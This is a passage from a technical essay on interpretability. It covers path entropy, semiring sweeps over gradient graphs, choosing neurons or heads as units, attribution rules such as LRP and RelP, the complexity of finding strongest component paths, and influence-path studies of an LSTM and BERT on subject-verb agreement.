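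The model doesn't need these special coordinates. Elhage and colleagues rotated a trained RMSNorm model at random, and the loss rose by far less than it varies between training runs. Models trained with rotations built in performed as well as the original. A low entropy over the stream's coordinates could therefore be partly a side effect of Adam. We would need a reason to measure entropy in those coordinates rather than others.

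### Neurons, heads and learned features

The hidden units inside an MLP block, usually called neurons, are a better choice. Each neuron applies its nonlinearity separately, which rules out general rotations. In the construction of *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), the residual stream can undergo any rotation, but the neurons can only be reordered, which leaves the set of path weights unchanged.

We can avoid counting paths through individual coordinates of the stream by using neurons as the nodes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the stream. If a later neuron reads the stream with weights $\mathbf{u}$, and nothing else lies between them, the direct edge between them has weight $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}$ times the later neuron's local derivative. Rotating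 the stream rotates both vectors together, so their dot product doesn't change. So if we first sum the contributions of all the coordinates in the ordinary way, and apply max-product or entropy only to the resulting edges between neurons, rotation can't change the answer. However, the graph has many more edges, since every neuron can feed every neuron in every later layer.

The architecture also keeps attention heads separate, but not the coordinates within a head. *Privacy from Symmetry* rotates a head's queries and keys together, which leaves their dot products, and therefore the attention proportions, unchanged. This is a reason to treat each head as one unit. An edge between heads is then a matrix, and reducing it to a single number loses information. Its norm, a measure of its size, doesn't depend on the coordinates, but the product of two matrices' norms can exceed the norm of their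 product. In the example where the input feeds only unit 1 and the output depends only on unit 2, both norms are 1 but the actual effect is 0.

The third candidate is a set of features learned by another model. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a clear meaning. Anthropic (2025) describes its approach as finding features and then the circuits in which they interact. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature typically combines a huge number of neurons, so circuits can become intractably large. Their transcoders avoid this by learning a sparse approximation of the whole MLP block.

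Learned features imitate the original network imperfectly, so using them changes more than its description. Even the gradient may differ, and some of the path weight passes through an error term with no clear meaning. A larger dictionary may also split one feature into several narrower ones, which would affect path entropy much like replacing $2x$ with $x + x$.

Another option is to change the network itself. *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has few connections.

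### Are neurons natural units?

Researchers turned to learned features because individual neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated things. Several studies in 2026 challenged this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for small sets of units that could account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The sets of neurons they found were about 100 times smaller than the sets of MLP output coordinates, which belong to the residual stream. We would expect this if neurons are privileged and the stream's coordinates are not. With a better scoring method, they found about 200 neurons that reproduced the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly when all other neurons were set to their average activations.

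A small set of neurons can still contain many paths. If the 200 neurons were spread evenly over ten layers and each neuron fed every neuron in the next layer, there would be $20^{10}$ paths through all ten layers, or about ten trillion.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

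The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, although some had mixed roles.

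*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated kinds of question, about the password cracker John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, and promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

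inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the sparsity test to 23 models, keeping the permitted rise in loss at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The model that Tigges and colleagues had tested needed 12% of its active neurons once inneratom-ai included the expert that processes every token. Path entropy has the same ambiguity, since the effective number of paths can rise while its share of all paths falls.

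I find the case for neurons over residual coordinates convincing because both the architecture and the experiments support it, but they don't show that neurons are the only defensible units. Replacing a neuron with two identical copies, each with half the output weight, raises the entropy without changing the function. Training may also produce near-copies, like the units that the tropical method merged in VGG, so even a neuron-level entropy may count redundant units as separate routes.

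### Other edge weights

So far we have changed the graph and kept local derivatives as edge weights. But the local derivative is close to zero when a unit is saturated, meaning that its output has levelled off, so any path through the unit looks negligible even if the unit is fully on. For example, the sigmoid $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ at $u = 10$ has an output of 0.99995 but a derivative of only 0.000045.

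DeepLIFT, an older attribution method, uses the change from a reference input instead of the derivative. If the reference gives $u = 0$, where the output is 0.5, the edge weight is $(0.99995 - 0.5)/10 \approx 0.05$, about 1,100 times the derivative. The semiring sweeps can also combine these weights, as long as each edge has a single label.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output's value and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer. In the basic rule, the edge from $i$ to $j$ receives the share of $j$'s input that comes from $i$:

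$$\frac{w_{ij} h_i}{\sum_k w_{kj} h_k}$$

where $h_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them. In the four-path example at $x = 1$, unit $b$ is −1 and unit $d$ is −5. The path through them has shares 1, 4/5 and 5/7, whose product is 4/7. Its gradient path weight was 4 and the output is 7.

Each activation between the input $x$ and the output appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator along the path, so it cancels, leaving the gradient path weight multiplied by $x$ and divided by the output. The same happens along active paths in a ReLU network if biases count as inputs. All paths from one input are therefore rescaled by the same factor, which changes neither their entropy nor which path is largest in absolute value. This agrees with the known result, cited in *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019), that basic LRP in such networks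 is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input.

Newer rules for transformers do change the relative weights of paths. RelP, the scoring method that Arora and colleagues used, keeps the network's forward pass but treats parts of it as constants in the backward pass:

| Operation | Rule in RelP | Effect on paths |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | hold the size of the vector constant | removes the paths through that size |
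| SiLU activation, $u\,\sigma(u)$ | hold $\sigma(u)$ constant | gives the edge weight $\sigma(u)$ |
| Attention | hold the proportions constant | removes all paths through queries and keys |
| Product of two activations | halve both derivatives | halves a path's weight at each product |

The SiLU rule gives a nonzero weight at the point where SiLU is flat. At $u = -1.28$, SiLU reaches its minimum and its derivative is 0, but the RelP weight is about 0.22. The last row is the half rule, which also appears in AttnLRP, an earlier version of LRP for transformers. Without this rule, the two factors of $u \times v$ would each receive credit for the whole product. The rule also reduces the weight of paths that pass through many gated MLPs, since each of these contains such a product.

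The choice of rule for attention can change which paths look strongest. In BERT's last layer, Du and colleagues found that most of the subject's strongest paths went through the keys, but RelP's rule gives every path through a key a weight of 0. RelP can therefore trace what information a head moves but not why the head attends to one word more than another, whereas local derivatives include both effects.

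Arora and colleagues found that RelP usually identified smaller and more faithful circuits than integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over a range of inputs. RelP needed one backward pass instead of ten. This supports RelP's scores for individual neurons, but it doesn't show whether the same weights give more meaningful path entropies.

### Long products of non-negative matrices

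Sixt and colleagues found a more general problem with modified edge weights. Several attribution methods use only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the backward signal by a matrix without negative entries. The columns of such a matrix all lie in the same quadrant. Multiplying it by another such matrix produces positive mixtures of these columns, which lie in a narrower cone. They proved that the product approaches a rank-one matrix if the layers' matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal.

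A rank-one matrix sends every vector to the same line. After enough layers, the choice of starting output therefore makes almost no difference, and the last layers can change only the scale or sign of the explanation. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, one such method gave practically the same map for both answers.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in networks including VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and compared the directions of the resulting vectors at each layer. For every method except basic LRP and DeepLIFT, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means identical directions.

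They didn't study total absolute path weight or path entropy, but the sweep for $Z$ also multiplies non-negative matrices, so we should expect the same problem. Consider a linear network with two units per layer, where every layer computes $h_1' = 2h_1 - h_2$ and $h_2' = h_1 + 2h_2$. After five layers, the statistics for the two inputs are:

| Statistic for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Output 1 | Output 2 |
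|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −38, −41 | 41, −38 |
| Total absolute weight | 122, 121 | 121, 122 |
| Top path, absolute weight | 32, 16 | 16, 32 |
| Path entropy | 2.47, 2.50 | 2.50, 2.47 |

The gradients of the two outputs are at right angles at any depth. The total absolute weights are almost the same for both outputs. The entropies also converge with depth. From $x_1$, they are 0.50 and 0.69 after two layers, and 2.47 and 2.50 after five.

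The top path still distinguishes the outputs here because the theorem applies to ordinary addition, not maxima. It would not distinguish them if all the strongest paths went through one shared unit. Negative weights don't guarantee that the gradients stay on different lines either. If we change $h_2'$ to $-h_1 + 2h_2$, the gradients after five layers are (122, −121) and (−121, 122), which lie on almost the same line.

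Skip connections add an identity matrix to each layer, which slows the convergence, but perhaps not by much. Suppose a residual stream has 512 coordinates and every absolute derivative within a block is 0.01. After six blocks, the total absolute weight from one coordinate to each of the others is about 103, and to itself about 104. Real derivatives are less uniform, so this calculation only shows that six blocks could be enough to make these totals nearly equal.

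The theorem applies to different starting points in one gradient graph, so it doesn't imply that two sentences will have similar entropies, because each sentence has its own matrices. Comparing two tokens in the same sentence is riskier, since their entropies may differ mainly because of the first few layers. One control for the BERT experiment would be to replace the difference between "have" and "has" with the difference between two unrelated words. If the entropies barely changed, we could learn little from them about verb agreement.

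### Comparisons on a fixed graph

One reply to these examples is to choose a graph, state it and use it for every input. If the operations, units and edge weights stay the same, a difference between the results for two sentences can't come from rewriting the network. Du and colleagues did this for their synthetic tasks.

This makes the comparison valid for the chosen graph, but another graph may reverse it. In the two-unit linear layer discussed earlier, suppose that the surrounding operations depend on the sentence. For sentence A, the only path with non-zero weight goes through unit 1 and has weight 1. For sentence B, all four edges have weight $1/\sqrt{2}$, so there are two paths of weight 1/2 and B has the higher entropy. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees does not change what the network computes, but it gives A two paths of weight 1/2 and B one path of weight 1, so A now has the higher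 entropy.

A difference between sentences is therefore more convincing if it also appears in other reasonable graphs. For a transformer, we could repeat the measurement after several random rotations of the residual stream, or use the edges between neurons, which these rotations don't affect.

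## Which path questions are cheap and which are hard

Repeating a measurement on several graphs is practical only if each sweep is fast. On a graph without cycles, a sweep in any semiring uses one $\otimes$ and at most one $\oplus$ per edge, so Du and colleagues give the running time as proportional to the number of edges, as in ordinary backpropagation. But this estimate counts semiring operations, and some semirings need far more arithmetic per operation than others.

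| Statistic | What each node stores | Arithmetic for each edge |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the strongest path | one number | one multiplication and one comparison |
| Path entropy | a pair of numbers | three multiplications and three additions |
| $k$ strongest paths | $k$ weights and $k$ back-pointers | $k$ multiplications and about $k$ comparisons |
| Number of paths of each length | one number per length | one addition per length |
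| List of all paths | every path from the node to the output | one step per path |

The rule applies even to the last row, because sets of paths form a semiring. But a statistic is easy to compute only if the elements of its semiring stay small, and these sets can grow very large. On the thirty-layer graph from the first section, a single operation near the input would have to handle half a billion paths.

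Memory can also be a problem, because a program that stores a label for every edge needs memory proportional to the number of edges. The three fully connected layers in the first section have two million edges but only 3,000 nodes. Maene and De Raedt proved that memory proportional to the number of nodes is enough for logical circuits, because the program can recompute each label from the values at the nodes.

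### Edges in a transformer

The number of scalar edges in a transformer is roughly its number of weights times the number of tokens, since each weight acts once on every token. The six-layer BERT that Du and colleagues studied has about 3.1 million weights per layer, assuming its MLP blocks are four times as wide as the residual stream, as is usual. A 20-token sentence then gives about 380 million edges. Attention adds comparatively few edges when it mixes tokens.

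Ordinary backpropagation handles these edges with matrix multiplication, for which graphics processors have special circuits. Path entropy can use the same circuits. Let $W$ hold the absolute local derivatives of one layer, and let the vectors $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{r}$ hold the first and second entries of the pairs. The sweep through the layer is then

$$\mathbf{z}' = W\mathbf{z}, \qquad \mathbf{r}' = W\mathbf{r} + (W \circ \log W)\,\mathbf{z}$$

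where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. This takes three ordinary matrix products.

Finding the strongest path requires taking a maximum where these circuits add, so it can take longer than computing the entropy, even though its semiring is simpler. If an upper bound is enough, we can run an ordinary sweep with $\lvert w \rvert^4$ on each edge and take the fourth root of the result. In the running example, this gives $339^{1/4} \approx 4.29$, compared with the true value of 4.

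### Measured running times

Du and colleagues report that a single sentence takes several minutes for three semirings together. They also report about 10 CPU-hours for all their experiments, and the strongest-path experiment alone used 670 sentences, so the average must have been under a minute per sentence. Most of even that time was probably overhead in their library, because a modern processor can do a few hundred million multiplications and additions in well under a second.

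Maene and De Raedt timed several methods on 100 logical circuits from a 2021 competition. In the sum-product semiring, their optimized method took 7.8 milliseconds on average, a naive version took 289 and PyTorch took 7,662. JAX ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes. They label the naive version with Du and colleagues' name, but they timed a variant of their own Rust program, not Du and colleagues' brunoflow. They attribute PyTorch's slowness to the size of the graphs, which contain a huge number of tiny operations. A transformer consists of a few large operations, so I expect PyTorch to do much better on one.

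*Streaming Structured Inference with Flash-SemiCRF* (Johnson, Goralski and colleagues, 2026) shows how much faster a sweep can become without changing the semiring. The model divides a sequence into labelled segments, such as speech into phonemes, and sums over all possible divisions in the log semiring. Its graph has an edge for every combination of end position, segment length and pair of labels. For a million positions, segments of up to 200 positions and six labels, storing the edges would take 29 gigabytes.

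Their program instead stores running totals of the scores, which take 24 megabytes, and calculates each edge's weight when it needs it. On a collection of speech recordings, one pass through the training data took 175 seconds, compared with 4,430 for an earlier library, and inference took 7 seconds, compared with 1,243. The new program does at least as much arithmetic as before but moves much less data. A similar approach could work for gradient graphs, because a linear layer applies the same weights to every token, but Johnson and colleagues did not test this.

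### The strongest component path

Faster software doesn't help with questions that no small semiring can answer. One example is finding the strongest component path, meaning the one with the largest weight. A component path might go through one attention head or skip connection in each layer, and its weight is the sum of the weights of all the scalar paths inside it.

Suppose a stream has two coordinates, and we choose component A or B in the first layer and C or D in the second. For an input of 1, A writes 5 to the first coordinate and 0 to the second, while B writes 3 to both. C outputs twice the sum of the coordinates, and D outputs the first coordinate minus the second.

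| Component path | Via coordinate 1 | Via coordinate 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then C | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A, then D | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B, then C | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| B, then D | 3 | −3 | 0 |

The strongest scalar path has weight 10 and goes through A and C. The strongest component path goes through B and C and has a total weight of 12, although neither of its scalar paths weighs more than 6.

A max-product sweep can keep one continuation at each node because the same continuation is best however a path reached the node. But when components pass on lists of numbers, the best continuation depends on the list. If D computed three times the first coordinate minus the second, D would be better after A (15 against 10) but C would still be better after B (12 against 6), so the sweep would have to keep both. In a deeper network, each sequence of earlier choices can produce a different list, and the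 number of sequences multiplies with every layer.

Wu and He study a general form of this problem in *Optimal switching sequence for switched linear systems* (2018), in which one of several matrices is chosen at each step to maximize the final result. One application is deciding the order in which to give antibiotics. Their exact algorithm discards any list of numbers that is a weighted average of others. For example, (4, 1.5) is midway between (5, 0) and (3, 3), so no linear continuation can make it better than both.

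The number of remaining lists can still grow exponentially, but it grows only linearly with the number of steps if at most one of the matrices has rank greater than one. A choice between individual MLP neurons and the skip connection meets this condition. Each neuron reads one number from the stream and writes a multiple of one fixed vector, so its matrix has rank one, and only the skip connection has a higher rank. Finding the strongest path through neurons is therefore easy, which is another reason to prefer them as nodes. The guarantee doesn't apply to BERT heads, because each head handles 64 numbers per token.

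### Why the problem is NP-hard

Wu and He proved that the general problem is NP-hard, even with two matrices whose entries are all 0 or 1. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of clauses. Each clause contains three literals joined by "or".

The proof gives each clause a marker that starts at the first of $2n + 1$ places. At step $i$, the choice between two matrices sets variable $i$ to true or false. The marker normally moves forward one place, but it jumps $n + 1$ places when a choice first satisfies its clause. After $n$ steps, the marker is at the last place if the clause is satisfied and at place $n + 1$ if it isn't.

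Take the clause "$y_1$ or not $y_3$ or $y_4$" with four variables. If $y_1$ and $y_3$ are both false, the marker visits places 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9. The number of markers at the last place equals the number of satisfied clauses, so maximizing it decides whether all the clauses can be true together. (The printed proof has a minus sign in the objective, which would minimize this number instead.)

This reduction applies exactly to networks with two parallel linear components in each layer. All the weights are non-negative, so taking absolute values makes no difference. Adding skip connections doesn't make the problem easy either, because we can give each layer its own coordinates to read and write, so that a path that skips a layer never reaches the output. But the stream has to get wider as the formula gets longer, so the proof doesn't cover networks of fixed width.

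The most probable string in a hidden Markov model is the one with the largest total probability over all its tag sequences. Each word selects a matrix of probabilities, so finding this string is a component-path problem with one coordinate per tag. It is also a case of marginal MAP, the problem of finding the most probable values of some variables while summing over the others. De Campos (2010) proved in *New Results for the MAP Problem in Bayesian Networks* that marginal MAP is NP-hard for models with this structure, even if each variable has a bounded number of states.

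Marginal MAP can be harder still. *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (Park and Darwiche, 2011) showed that the general problem is complete for NP$^{\text{PP}}$, a class in which even checking one candidate can require a very hard sum. This result doesn't carry over to component paths, because we can compute the weight of any single path quickly by multiplying matrices. The paper's result for polytrees, models whose graphs have no loops even if we ignore edge directions, is a closer match. For polytrees, marginal MAP is NP-complete and hard to approximate, although summing alone and maximizing alone are both easy.

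de Campos also found an algorithm that gets as close as we like to the best answer in polynomial time if the model has a simple enough structure and a bounded number of states. This should carry over to component paths with non-negative weights and a fixed width. But it treats the width as a constant, and 512 coordinates per token is a very large constant. Negative weights can cancel, so they fall outside the guarantee.

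NP-hardness describes how computing time grows with the size of the problem, so small cases can still be manageable. Choosing one of eight heads or the skip connection in each of six layers gives $9^6 = 531{,}441$ component paths, which a computer could check one by one. Twelve layers with twelve heads each give about 23 trillion. NP-hardness doesn't mean that computing time must grow exponentially, but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem.

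### Averages over inputs

The same difficulty arises if we look for the scalar path with the highest average weight over many inputs. Suppose three paths have weights of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6) on two sentences. The last path has the highest average, 6, but it isn't the top path for either sentence, so finding the top path for each sentence and comparing the results would miss it.

We can treat each input as one coordinate of a stream. An edge then multiplies each coordinate by the edge's label for that input, and finding the path with the largest average weight again means taking a maximum over sums. This corresponds to marginal MAP in a naive Bayes model, where several features depend on one unknown class. Here the class is the input, and the features are the choices along the path.

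de Campos proved that this case is NP-hard if the number of classes is unlimited, and that no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the best answer unless P = NP. The match is exact if the edge labels for different inputs can be any non-negative numbers. In a trained network they all come from the same parameters, so the result doesn't settle the matter for a particular architecture.

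### An easier question about component paths

We can measure how concentrated the component paths are without finding the strongest one. Let $\mathbf{x}_c$ be the list of numbers that component path $c$ has produced so far, and let the sweep store the matrix

$$S = \sum_c \mathbf{x}_c \mathbf{x}_c^\top$$

If the next layer's components have matrices $M_1, \dots, M_m$, the new value of $S$ is $\sum_j M_j S M_j^\top$. At the output, $S$ is a single number, the sum of the squared weights of all component paths.

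In the example with A, B, C and D, this sum is $10^2 + 5^2 + 12^2 + 0^2 = 269$, so no component path can have a weight above $\sqrt{269} \approx 16.4$. None of the weights is negative, so their total absolute weight equals the ordinary gradient, 27. The effective number of component paths at $q = 2$ is therefore $27^2/269 \approx 2.7$, and the strongest path must have a weight of at least $269/27 \approx 9.96$.

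This requires a matrix with an entry for every pair of coordinates, or about 105 million entries for a sentence of 20 tokens with 512 coordinates each.

### Guided Pattern Refinement

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, looked for strong component paths with a greedy search, Guided Pattern Refinement. A pattern is a sequence of components that stands for all the paths through them. Its influence is the total weight of these paths, averaged over points on a line between the sentence and a baseline made of mask tokens. The search works as follows:

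1. Start with a pattern that contains only an input word and the output, so it covers every path between them.
2. At the first layer, try adding each token's embedding in turn, and keep the one that gives the largest influence.
3. Do the same at each later layer, without changing the earlier choices.
4. Between each pair of neighbouring embeddings, choose the attention head or skip connection that gives the largest influence.

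If a word's total influence is negative, the search looks for the most negative pattern instead.

Evaluating a pattern takes little work because the chain rule turns its influence at each point into a product of matrices. A typical sentence has at least $10^{11}$ paths through heads and skip connections. The greedy search tries only about 150 candidates for a word in a 20-token sentence, because it adds up the choices at each layer instead of multiplying them. One agreement sentence took about half a minute on a graphics processor. Only the earlier method, which listed every path, takes exponential time, although Du and colleagues describe the greedy search that way too.

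The search can miss the best answer. In the example with A, B, C and D, the paths through A total 15 and those through B total 12, so the search chooses A, then C, and ends with a weight of 10 instead of 12. The error can be much larger. If one component leads to 1,000 component paths of weight 1, and another leads to only one, of weight 900, the search chooses the first component and ends with a weight of 1 instead of 900.

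Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their search has no guarantee. They compared the patterns it found for 100 words in each of two tasks with 1,000 random patterns per word. On average, the patterns of embeddings for the agreement task beat 999.96 of the 1,000 random ones, and the other patterns beat all 1,000.

This shows that the search is much better than chance, but not that it comes close to the best pattern. At a rate of 0.04 in 1,000, about 40 in a million patterns would still be better. Even if a million of the $10^{11}$ more detailed patterns were better, a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 1% chance of including one.

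Lu and colleagues add that an exact, fast search would be possible for plain gradients, but that averaging over inputs prevents it. This is true if each node is a single number. But their nodes are whole embeddings, so the search has to take a maximum over sums even for a single input.

### Circuit discovery

Path searches concern only the gradient graph, whereas circuit discovery looks for a small part of a network that can reproduce the whole network's behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard circuit discovery is for multilayer perceptrons. They call a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed.

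Deciding whether a sufficient circuit of a given size exists for one input is NP-complete. If the circuit must work for every possible input, the problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class that is probably larger than NP. Counting the sufficient circuits for one input is #P-complete, whereas counting paths takes a single sweep. A path's weight is a product of fixed edge labels, but a neuron's effect on a circuit depends on which other neurons are present, so the effects of individual neurons can't be combined in a similar way.

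Adolfi and colleagues also found that keeping the network shallow doesn't make the search easy, assuming that the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are different. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, so the NP-completeness results are more secure.

It is easier to find a sufficient circuit in which at least one neuron is known to be necessary. One way is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. This takes polynomial time, but the circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular greedy methods succeed at this easier task, which would explain why the circuits they find often aren't minimal and can fail on other inputs.

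*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) partly avoids the search by giving every edge a score instead of deciding whether it belongs to the circuit. Semiring sweeps can compute such scores with little compute, for example each edge's share of the total absolute path weight. But if we keep only the edges with the highest scores, the remaining network may not give the same output, so we would have to run it to check.

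## What has been measured: concentrated or distributed computation

Before Du and colleagues proposed semiring backpropagation, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had measured how much influence a few paths carry and tested whether those paths were enough to give the right answer. They studied an LSTM in 2020 and BERT in 2021, mostly on subject-verb agreement. They found that a path can be enough even when it carries a small share of the total influence.

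### The main path in an LSTM

An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a list of numbers, the cell state, from each word to the next. At each word it computes a candidate state, which is new content for the cell state. It also computes gates, which control how much to write, keep and pass on. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia.

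They wanted to trace only the subject's grammatical number, so they used the midpoint between the embeddings of, say, "boy" and "boys" as a neutral word. They averaged each path's weight along the line from the neutral word to the real one and multiplied by the difference between the two. The resulting attributions $\alpha_p$ add up to the full change in the output:

$$\sum_p \alpha_p = q(\text{sentence}) - q(\text{sentence with the neutral subject})$$

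Here $q$ is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the incorrect one. Each node was a whole gate or state, so the paths are component paths.

The same path had the largest average attribution in every type of sentence. It goes through the candidate states of both layers at the subject, then stays in the second layer's cell state until the verb. The table gives the path's share of all positive attribution.

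| Between subject and verb | Number of paths | Share, singular subject | Share, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 16 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| a phrase such as "behind the tree" | 6,946 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| a phrase and an adverb | 41,561 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The path doesn't come first in every sentence. With plural subjects, it failed to beat a randomly chosen path 7–9% of the time.

As the sentences get longer, the path's share of the positive attribution falls, but it becomes a larger multiple of an equal share. A share of 0.47 is about 7.5 times an equal share among 16 paths, and 0.03 is more than 1,200 times an equal share among 41,561. The other paths still hold 93–97% of the positive attribution in the longest sentences, so the computation is not concentrated in a few paths that hold most of the weight.

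Lu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the other paths contribute little compared with the main one. This could be true if the other paths mostly cancel each other out. Suppose the positive attributions total 100 and the negative ones −90. A path with 5% of the positive total then contributes 5 to a net effect of 10, or half of it. We can't tell from the share of positive attribution alone whether the other paths cancel.

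### Keeping or removing the main path

Lu and colleagues also tested the path by keeping the two candidate states at the subject and replacing all other candidate states and gates with their averages over the dataset. They then did the reverse, and repeated both tests for the intervening noun, such as "tree". Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

| What still responds to the sentence | Phrase | Phrase and adverb |
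|---|---|---|
| everything | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| only the subject's candidate states | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| everything except the subject's candidate states | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| everything except the intervening noun's candidate states | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Keeping only the subject's candidate states preserves about half of the model's advantage over guessing. Replacing them removes nearly all of that advantage on average. But when a plural subject is followed by a phrase with a singular noun, accuracy falls to 0.24, well below chance, because the model now makes the verb agree with the wrong noun. For the same reason, the model improves when the intervening noun's states are replaced instead.

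The first test isolates the main path better than the second. It fixes every other gate, which leaves the main path as essentially the only route from the subject to the verb, so it measures what that path can do alone. The second test blocks all paths through the subject's candidate states, including many besides the main one. The drop to 0.51 therefore doesn't show that a path with 5–10% of the attribution is indispensable.

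The results for individual neurons are clearer. The part of the main path that runs through the second layer's cell state divides into 650 paths, one for each unit, and two units consistently had the highest attribution. An earlier ablation study of the same model had singled out the same two units.

### Patterns in BERT

In their BERT study, Lu and colleagues used component paths through embeddings, attention heads and skip connections, which they found with the greedy search described in the previous section. They covered agreement, reflexive pronouns ("himself" or "themselves") and sentiment, where the model decides whether a short text is positive or negative. For each sentence, they collected the patterns of all the words that favoured the correct answer. They then set every component outside these patterns to zero and ran the model again.

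| Task | Patterns' share of paths, in millionths | Share of positive influence | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, patterns only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, object relative clause | 1.8 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Agreement, subject relative clause | 1.7 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Agreement, sentence complement | 1.6 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Agreement, prepositional phrase | 1.5 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
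| Reflexive pronoun, number | 1.3 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Reflexive pronoun, gender | 1.3 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Sentiment | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

The two tasks with the lowest shares of influence, gender and sentiment, had the highest accuracy after ablation. The agreement tasks had the largest shares but lower accuracy, so a larger share did not correspond to a more sufficient pattern. Random patterns with the same number of components gave an accuracy of about 0.5 on every task.

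The sentiment result is hard to compare directly with the others because it comes from a model with twelve layers and twelve heads, instead of six layers and eight heads. The larger model has more paths. Relative to the fraction of paths it covers, the sentiment pattern is the most concentrated. It holds about 300,000 times an equal share, compared with roughly 100,000 times for the other tasks.

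Much of the accuracy loss in the agreement tasks comes from allowing only one attention head or skip connection at each step. When the researchers kept the chosen embeddings but left all the heads between them intact, accuracy was at least 0.96 on every task. These broader patterns accounted for 22–33% of the positive influence on the language tasks and 7% on sentiment.

The accuracies after ablation are also inflated. On gender, the broader patterns scored 0.99, while the full model scored 0.73. For the agreement and pronoun tasks, the output was the score of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, and the researchers kept only the words that raised this difference. The selection therefore used the correct answer. A useful control would keep the words that favour the wrong answer instead. If accuracy then fell close to zero, the test would mainly show that some components can push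 the model either way.

### Skip connections and consistency

Skip connections made up 75.4% of the non-embedding components in Lu and colleagues' more detailed patterns. Du and colleagues' strongest paths also mostly followed skip connections, but perhaps only because max-product compares routes one at a time. That explanation doesn't apply to Lu and colleagues' result, because they add up all the routes inside each component, although each head is still compared separately. When they replaced each skip connection in a pattern with all the attention heads at the same place, accuracy fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, so the heads could not substitute for the skip connections.

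They also measured whether BERT uses the same pattern in different sentences. If $p_n$ is the fraction of sentences whose pattern includes component $n$, the pattern entropy of a graph $G$ is

$$\frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{n \in G} \big( -p_n \log p_n - (1 - p_n) \log (1 - p_n) \big)$$

A component adds 0.56 nats to the sum if it appears in three of four patterns, and nothing if it appears in all four. Across the six agreement and pronoun tasks, lower pattern entropy was associated with a larger average margin between the correct and incorrect answers.

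Pattern entropy is unrelated to path entropy, despite the similar name. A network could spread its gradient evenly over a billion paths in every sentence and always have the same top pattern, which would give high path entropy and zero pattern entropy. It could also use a single path in each sentence but a different one every time, which would give low path entropy and high pattern entropy.

### Small shares and redundancy

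A network can stay accurate when we keep only a path that holds a small share of the weight. In a small example, a hundred units each pass on the input $x = 1$, and the network answers "yes" if their sum is above 0. Each path holds 1% of the weight, so the path entropy is as high as possible. But if we keep any one unit and set the others to zero, the sum is 1 and the answer is still "yes".

In the other, two units each pass on $x = 1$, and the network outputs "yes" if their sum is above 1.5. Each path holds 50% of the weight, but neither alone is enough to produce a "yes".

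The first network is distributed in that its gradient is spread out, but its paths are redundant. The second has few paths, all of them necessary. BERT's sentiment result could reflect redundancy, since many words and heads may support the same answer. Redundancy is easy to find when the measure is accuracy on a choice between two answers, because the reduced network only has to get the sign of the difference right. In the first network, for example, the sum fell from 100 to 1 and the answer didn't change.

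### Reproducing the full prediction

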